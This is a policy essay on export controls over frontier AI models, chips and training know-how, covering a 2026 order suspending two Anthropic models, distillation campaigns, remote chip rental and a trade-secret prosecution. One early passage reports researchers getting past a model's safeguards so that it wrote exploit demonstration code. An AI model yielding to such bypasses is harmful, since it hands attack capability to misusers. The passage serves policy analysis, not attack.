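| What the customer keeps | Spent fuel, unless the supplier takes it back | Past answers | Any model it has trained |

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report.

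On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it until further notice to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

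Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad. Lutnick cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the power to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not explain what either model could do for those services.

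Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass, and objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it had tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the order did not keep that ability from anyone. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the government has not published its own evidence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously.

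On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

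The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 still required a licence. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 resumed the next day, after nearly three weeks, but Mythos 5 returned only to an approved set of American organisations.

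By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

### From a private letter to a voluntary framework

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

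Kessler said the current framework for releasing frontier models was an executive order signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early use. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

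That makes the framework less voluntary than its name suggests. Another developer had already adapted by 26 June, when it released its newest models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release. A supplier government can influence who gets a hosted model without a formal licensing system, as long as developers believe it will use its export powers again.

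### Whether using a model is an export

Sending someone a model's weights would probably count as releasing technology, because the weights are the working model. It is much less clear that using the model to answer someone's question would count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on "deemed exports", which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A user of Fable sends and receives text but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

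Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not count remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

The government's best reply probably depends on distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. If a rival can learn enough from a model's answers, selling those answers slowly releases the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. This is a good answer under the present rules but less convincing as policy, since a distiller can gain useful abilities without reconstructing the original weights.

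The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. That might cover an answer about a restricted weapon component, but it does not fit the June order, which controlled two whole models without naming any item they would help to build.

The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its grounds, since the department used a power aimed at the military intelligence services of a few countries to restrict Canadians. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew it a week later. The department has not renounced its reading of the law, so developers have to allow for another such letter.

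### Trusted partners and the problem of nationality

The order also shut out America's allies. On the Monday after the order, at a dinner opening the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several member countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that the partners could have been countries or companies. The allies argued that better models would strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, particularly from China. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement.

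Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). But Anthropic describes the organisations he approved as American, so the allies had gained little more than a term for what they wanted.

The list did remove the need to check each user's nationality, which is hard for developers to do. A developer can tell which company's account a request comes from, but not the nationality of the person using it. Checking identity when someone opens an account would still leave gaps, because many businesses build models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a request may come from a sales tool or an automated agent that serves staff in several countries. Lutnick made nationality irrelevant for everyone on the list by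 approving organisations together with their foreign employees. A lasting scheme for allies would probably have to do the same.

### What fuel importers already knew

Customers learned from the June order that a government could, in one evening, remove a service they relied on. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every system that used a frontier model and to prepare for further controls.

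Importers of nuclear fuel learned this decades ago. The United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but a 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over in the early 1980s. The United States had a serious reason to stop, since India had tested a nuclear device, but any importer could see that a supplier's legislature might change the terms of a contract after the reactor was running. McGoldrick gives such doubts as one reason countries want their own enrichment plants.

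A fuel importer has more time to react to a cutoff than a user of a hosted model such as Fable. Most power reactors run for a year or more between refuellings, and the operator can store spare fuel, but the model's user cannot store access for later.

But the user of a hosted model can switch to a slightly weaker one in minutes, or download an open-weight model that no supplier can withdraw, whereas a state that stops trusting its fuel suppliers needs years to build an enrichment plant. Unreliable supply therefore probably drives customers away faster in AI than in nuclear power, and their former supplier can no longer monitor them.

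A fuel reserve can reassure importers without giving anyone the means to enrich uranium, but a reserve that released model weights would give away the component itself. An AI equivalent would therefore have to run the model on its own chips and keep serving customers even when the developer's government objected. It is hard to imagine the US government allowing that for the strongest American models.

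### Distillation as a leak through the service

Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A customer who distils another company's model never obtains the original weights, so distillation is a slower and less complete leak than stealing the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service, in more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the companies reached it through resellers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected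 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge against those three companies and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing the campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the government was likely aware. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected such accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, which responded to American threats of sanctions and argued that distillation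 is widespread in both countries.

How much capability passes this way is harder to establish than how many questions the companies asked. Lambert, who has helped train open models himself, makes a rough estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together:

16.4 million exchanges × 10,000 to 25,000 tokens ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens

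That is a lot of data for the later stages of training. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data for one such stage of its Olmo 3 model. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek obtained at most about 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

He doubts that distillation was crucial even in the larger campaigns. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, so the distiller still needs chips and skilled people. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) likewise describes distilled data as a very good starting point but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

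The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* uses Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026 to argue the opposite, that distillation is essential to the rise of Chinese models. The papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers, some with military ties, are working hard on the method, but weaker evidence of how much any commercial model gained from it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the companies, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one developer. The White House accepted in April that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

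The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can check. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Fable 5, but CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government knew. Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that researchers doubt Moonshot had enough time. Fable was on sale for about 18 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, about three of them in June and the rest from 1 July. That is too short to build such a large model from Fable's answers, but it might have been enough to improve a nearly finished one.

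A distiller can learn only from the answers the host releases, so classifiers that block dangerous requests also limit what the distiller can copy. Hosts can also close suspicious accounts and share warnings with one another, though uncertainty about antitrust law has discouraged some sharing. The three agencies recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

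Congress is also considering a bill, advanced by a House committee in April, that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions. Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to prevent completely while developers sell access to their best models, and that restricting chips would achieve more. Blocking some of the traffic should still help, because a distiller's gain depends partly on how many useful answers it collects.

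### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

American export law controls the movement of items. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in a Malaysian data centre and uses it over the internet, the chip does not move, so the rental has generally been lawful, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. Cloud companies have based their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

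IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. This would increase China's total computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026, and is enough for about twenty simultaneous training runs of the size in the data-centre example, which used 32,000 chips. A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the rental ends. This is like letting a customer operate an enrichment plant remotely and keep the enriched uranium.

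The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for such use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to eeNews Europe. The Senate had not voted on its own version by the end of July. Freshfields thought at that time the measure had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

The two versions differ in ways that matter for hosted models:

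- The House bill covers remote use by any foreign person of any item under the export rules. It appears to include finished software, and therefore hosted models.
- The Senate bill covers only customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only the rental of basic computing infrastructure.

IAPS, a think tank, considers the Senate version too narrow because a Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform instead of bare machines, and recommends adding those platforms. If Congress also includes finished software, IAPS wants the bill to specify what the government may and may not control. The House version would give the Commerce Department much clearer authority for an order like the one of June 2026. The Senate sponsors' case for their bill makes that order look legally weaker, because Sen. McCormick's office (2025) stated that BIS, the department's export control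 bureau, "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely.

The department has acted without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule on large data centres abroad should narrow the gap at the sites where frontier training is most likely. Smaller rentals will be harder to police, especially if a customer splits its work among several providers.

### Hosted access and rented chips by the four tests

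Only three companies, all American, host the strongest models, and the US government has authority over all of them. The June order took effect within hours. But the companies just behind these three include Chinese developers that release their weights for free.

A hosted model's lead is short, because an open-weight model usually matches it within roughly three to seven months. Distillation may shorten that wait, though nobody has shown by how much. Rented chips are harder to replace, because a Chinese developer that loses access to 100,000 of them has to rent from another provider, smuggle chips, or wait for Huawei's.

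A supplier that hosts a model can monitor its use more closely than any nuclear inspector could. A company that rents out chips usually sees much less. The host can check each request as it arrives and refuse those it judges dangerous, though it will also refuse some harmless ones. But only the host can see this activity, and no neutral body can confirm what it does with customers' prompts. A foreign ministry may not want an American company to hold its prompts for 30 days.

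Hosted access is therefore a good substitute for handing over weights, but threatening to cut it off puts little pressure on customers who can go elsewhere. Washington could probably keep more of these customers by publishing its conditions for cutting off service, as the nuclear suppliers eventually did for enrichment exports. The private letter of 12 June gave even close allies no way to know whether they would qualify.

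## Training know-how

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model but does not learn how to train its successor. Developers have published some of the know-how that training requires. They keep some of it secret, although they could write it down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and documents do not convey.

### An example of each kind

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more training data. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a rule for this choice, after training more than 400 models of different sizes. By their rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each weight. At six operations per weight per token, a run of 10^26 operations gives:

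10^26 = 6 × weights × (20 × weights)

weights ≈ 9 × 10^11, and tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10^13

The best model for that budget therefore has about 0.9 trillion weights and trains on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepMind tested the rule by training a model a quarter the size of its previous best on more than four times as much data, using the same computing power. The smaller model did better. Developers who did not know the rule were wasting much of their computing power, and now anyone can apply it with a calculator.

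Google's internal documents on its AI supercomputers, for example, contain unpublished methods. They describe the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A thief was able to copy this information because Google's engineers had written it down for each other.

Tacit knowledge matters most when a long training run goes wrong, because someone has to judge whether a sudden jump in the model's error will pass or ruin weeks of work. Such jumps happened about 20 times when Google trained its PaLM model in 2022. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but they could not fully explain why, since the same data caused no trouble at a different point in training.

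Handling hardware failures takes similar judgement. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, the 32,000-chip run in the data-centre example would stop about every hour and a half. Meta's team still kept the chips doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, and an inexperienced team would struggle to match that.

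### What bomb designers could not write down

Sociologists' closest studies of how tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology are about nuclear weapons. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing a bomb depends partly on skill that passes from person to person and can be lost if nobody practises it.

Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Practical jobs that had looked simple, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, had turned into research programmes.

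MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

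Other programmes found that documents were not enough. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi note that Soviet designers set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time was spent producing plutonium, so the delay was not due only to missing tacit knowledge. Dennis gives a clearer example, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying new designs.

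MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, a later generation would have to reinvent them. They admit that reinvention would be easier than the original invention, because the new designers would know that a bomb is possible, could borrow skills from civil nuclear power, and might settle for a crude design. They compare the effect of tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. Dennis likewise expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop.

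### Quick experiments and slow ones

AI researchers can learn by trial and error much faster than bomb designers could. A nuclear test was expensive and gave mainly an overall result, so designers had to guess what had happened inside the bomb. An AI researcher can train a small model overnight and score it on a public benchmark in the morning, so a team without an experienced teacher can find many of its own mistakes within days.

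Engineers also build their skill into tools. Dennis says a method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers sold a machine that automated it. In AI, free software already saves copies of a model during training and restarts the run after a failure. Such tools reduce what a newcomer has to learn from experience.

The largest training runs are more like bomb tests, because a developer cannot afford to repeat them often and some faults appear only at full scale. Engineers can learn to handle those faults only if they have tens of thousands of chips to practise on. Export controls on chips therefore also make this tacit knowledge harder to gain, a benefit that estimates of China's computing power leave out.

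Even so, newcomers have caught up quickly. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI both started in 2023 and had models close to the frontier about a year and a half later. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already ran its own AI chips, and xAI hired researchers from leading laboratories, so a state with money and chips but no experienced staff would probably need longer, though much less than the decade it took to train a weapons designer.

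This skill seems unlikely to die out in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, because at least a dozen companies are constantly training large models. A long worldwide halt might have that effect, but a supplier that refuses to share its methods does not stop others from practising.

### How long one secret lasted

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Rivals still reproduced the advance quickly:

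| Date | Event | Days after o1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | 130 |
| 24 January 2025 | A Berkeley team reproduces the basic effect in a small model for about $30 | 134 |

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, by DeepSeek's figures. The core of DeepSeek's method fits on a page. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program checks which are right. The training software then gives each answer a score:

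score = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of steps, an early version of R1 learned to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own work, and its score on the competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

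DeepSeek may have had a head start, since it had published this scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI later suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, but o1's reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy, was hidden. Moonshot published a comparable method in the same week as R1, which suggests that several teams were close.

OpenAI had probably kept the method secret for much longer before o1's release. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning. If Q* was an early form of the same work, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of R1, and most of that lead came before the public saw a product. Once o1 was out, everyone knew the approach worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the same effect with the first atomic bombs, which convinced the Soviet government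 that building one was worth an all-out effort. A developer that wants to protect a method therefore gains more by delaying the product than by leaving details out of the announcement.

### Researchers who change employers

Experienced researchers often move between companies and take their tacit knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of OpenAI's researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

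Some researchers move from American companies to Chinese ones, across the boundary that export controls are meant to maintain. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. Nobody has accused either of taking documents, but they did not need documents to be useful to their new employers, just as Chinese lithography researchers could learn from former ASML engineers.

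China also trains a large part of the workforce itself. The think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47 per cent of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. DeepSeek's success therefore owed rather little to know-how that researchers brought home from American laboratories.

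### What the law can reach

Trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who takes its confidential information, and lets prosecutors bring charges. It does not stop rivals from discovering the same method independently or by studying a product, or former employees from using their general skills. It therefore protects internal documents reasonably well but tacit knowledge poorly.

Deemed-export rules could in principle go further, because they cover what a company tells its foreign staff. But they apply only to technology on the control list, which covers the design of advanced chips and has no clear entry for methods of training models. Even for chips, the American rule of October 2023 excluded deemed exports. The order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials might hesitate to make a permanent rule of that kind because it would affect many of the people who do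 the research, although it would exempt permanent residents.

The exemption for published research is a more basic limit on export controls. American export rules do not apply to unclassified technology that its owner has made freely available in a journal, at a conference or on a website. They also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A company can therefore free its own method from control by posting a paper, after which anyone can pass the method on. As a result, the controls cover only what developers already want to keep secret for commercial reasons.

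Congress could narrow the exemption, but US courts are reluctant to let the government suppress publication. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It failed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the lawsuit drew attention to the article and confirmed some of the author's guesses. The government would have even more trouble stopping a paper on reinforcement learning.

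Governments can also restrict travel. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain links to China's military. Beijing reportedly advised leading AI researchers in 2025 to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such limits can backfire. The United States detained the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1950 and deported him in 1955, and he then led China's missile programme. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate.

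### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a note-taking app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, covering the design of Google's chips and the software that links thousands of those chips together.

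Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and he then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The company wrote in one document that it had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him seem to be at work. Google noticed a new upload that month, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google discovered the earlier uploads at the end of the month, about 19 months after the first one.

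In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned those seven counts because he found too little evidence of that, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

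On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

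The defence argued at trial that there was no evidence Ding meant to use the documents for his start-up or for China's government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). We can therefore learn little from the case about how far such documents would help a rival, but more about deterrence. Ding was sentenced to one year in prison more than four years after the first upload, by which time Google had moved on to newer chips. A sentence that short is unlikely to deter someone who is offered a fortune by a foreign company.

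### The record and the price of secrecy

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, urged his colleagues to withhold their results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how AI researchers have interpreted this history. Katja Grace found that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best, but that his efforts probably helped lead to later censorship and made physicists think about how others might use their work.

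Secrecy may have worked best when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his group's measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a measurement of their own, relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Withholding papers could also reveal the secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

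In Hatz's account, Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas in AI will leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since a leading developer would have very little time to do it. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn stolen ideas into a bomb, partly because it had to produce plutonium. A rival that already has enough chips could use a leaked training method within weeks, so the time for safety work could be even shorter than the nuclear precedent suggests.

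Secrecy also has drawbacks when it works. Researchers outside the leading companies cannot look for dangers in a method they have never seen. For example, they could study R1's full reasoning as soon as DeepSeek released it, but not o1's. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation between countries.

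Safety research overlaps with the rest of a developer's research, so it is hard to publish one and keep the other secret. Training models on human preferences, for example, began partly as safety research, which OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Keeping the method secret would have slowed rivals, but also kept a basic safety method from everyone else. A few months' lead probably doesn't justify withholding most methods, but it might justify withholding one that made a model much more dangerous without making it easier to control.

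### When AI systems do the research

An AI system that can run experiments could make know-how easier to recreate. It could read the published papers and engineering logs, suggest why a run had failed, and try hundreds of fixes without an experienced engineer. If a model with these skills were released with open weights, anyone could download it. A state that had been refused foreign experts would then need fewer of them, though it would still need chips for the experiments.

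The same systems could also widen the gap. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. That is a small gain, but a developer that has the best model to itself can use it to improve the next one. If such a model doubled the pace of research and rivals had nothing comparable for six months, the leader would make a year's progress at the old pace in that time, while its rivals made half a year's.

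Both effects are likely, at different distances from the frontier. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, so AI assistants should help followers most with methods that are a year or two old. At the frontier, the advantage should go to whoever has the strongest unreleased model and the most chips.

Tacit knowledge has been hard to steal because it is spread across many people's experience. If an AI research system learns to manage large training runs, much of that skill will be in its weights, which a thief can copy in minutes. The engineers who used to do the work may lose the skill for lack of practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict. A country that rented such a model would then depend on the model's host for know-how as well as answers.

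### Holders, lead time and inspectability

Published training methods are available to everyone, so suppliers cannot withhold them. A handful of companies usually know each important unpublished method, and any of their senior researchers could take it to a competitor. At least a dozen companies, several of them Chinese, have the tacit knowledge to train a large model. Fewer have experience training on the largest clusters, and suppliers can keep that number down by withholding chips.

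Judging by o1, an unpublished method gives its developer a lead of about two to five months once a product has shown that the method works. If the developer keeps the product secret too, the lead is perhaps a year or more. One well-documented case is weak evidence, and other methods may be harder to guess. A new team with money, chips and some experienced people needs about a year and a half to come close to the frontier. Without experienced people, it might need several years, though AI assistants will probably shorten that.

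Inspectors have almost nothing to examine, because no instrument can show what an engineer remembers. Governments can see when a well-known researcher changes employer. Companies can log which files their staff open, but Google found Ding's first uploads in its logs only after it had another reason to search them.

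## Where a line between benign and dangerous use could be drawn

None of these components has a clear line between benign and dangerous use. A hospital, an advertising company and a weapons laboratory can all use the same chips, and sometimes the same model. In 2021 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed that a small change may be enough to turn one use into the other. Their program generated new drug molecules and penalized any that were likely to be poisonous. As an experiment, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the new target, including the nerve agent VX.

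A supplier cannot see a buyer's intentions, so it has to base the line on something it can observe. The candidates are the type of hardware, the size of a cluster, the amount of computing used in training, the abilities of the finished model, and the identity of the user.

### Hardware and cluster size

The American chip rules draw the line by processor performance. A customs officer can apply such a rule from a data sheet, but it does not distinguish benign uses from dangerous ones. A Chinese hospital that wants Blackwell chips to read scans faces the same presumption of denial as a military laboratory, and a weapons designer abroad can buy chips just under the thresholds. The rule makes sense as a way to limit a rival's total computing power.

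A limit on cluster size would separate benign from dangerous use a little better, since nobody needs 30,000 linked chips to read X-rays. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster able to do 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 32,000-chip site in the data-centre example is about a third of that size, so the rule would not cover it, yet an owner can make up for a smaller cluster by running it for longer. The rule would also cover a giant site that only answers users' questions.

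### Counting the operations in a training run

Most laws that single out frontier models do so by the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with a third in Illinois, as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

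A developer that crosses one of these thresholds has to publish documents and report accidents, but can still carry out the training run. Only the abandoned Diffusion Rule used a compute threshold to withhold something, namely the weights of closed models. A buyer who would get nothing above the threshold has a much stronger reason to stay just below it than a developer who would only have to publish and report.

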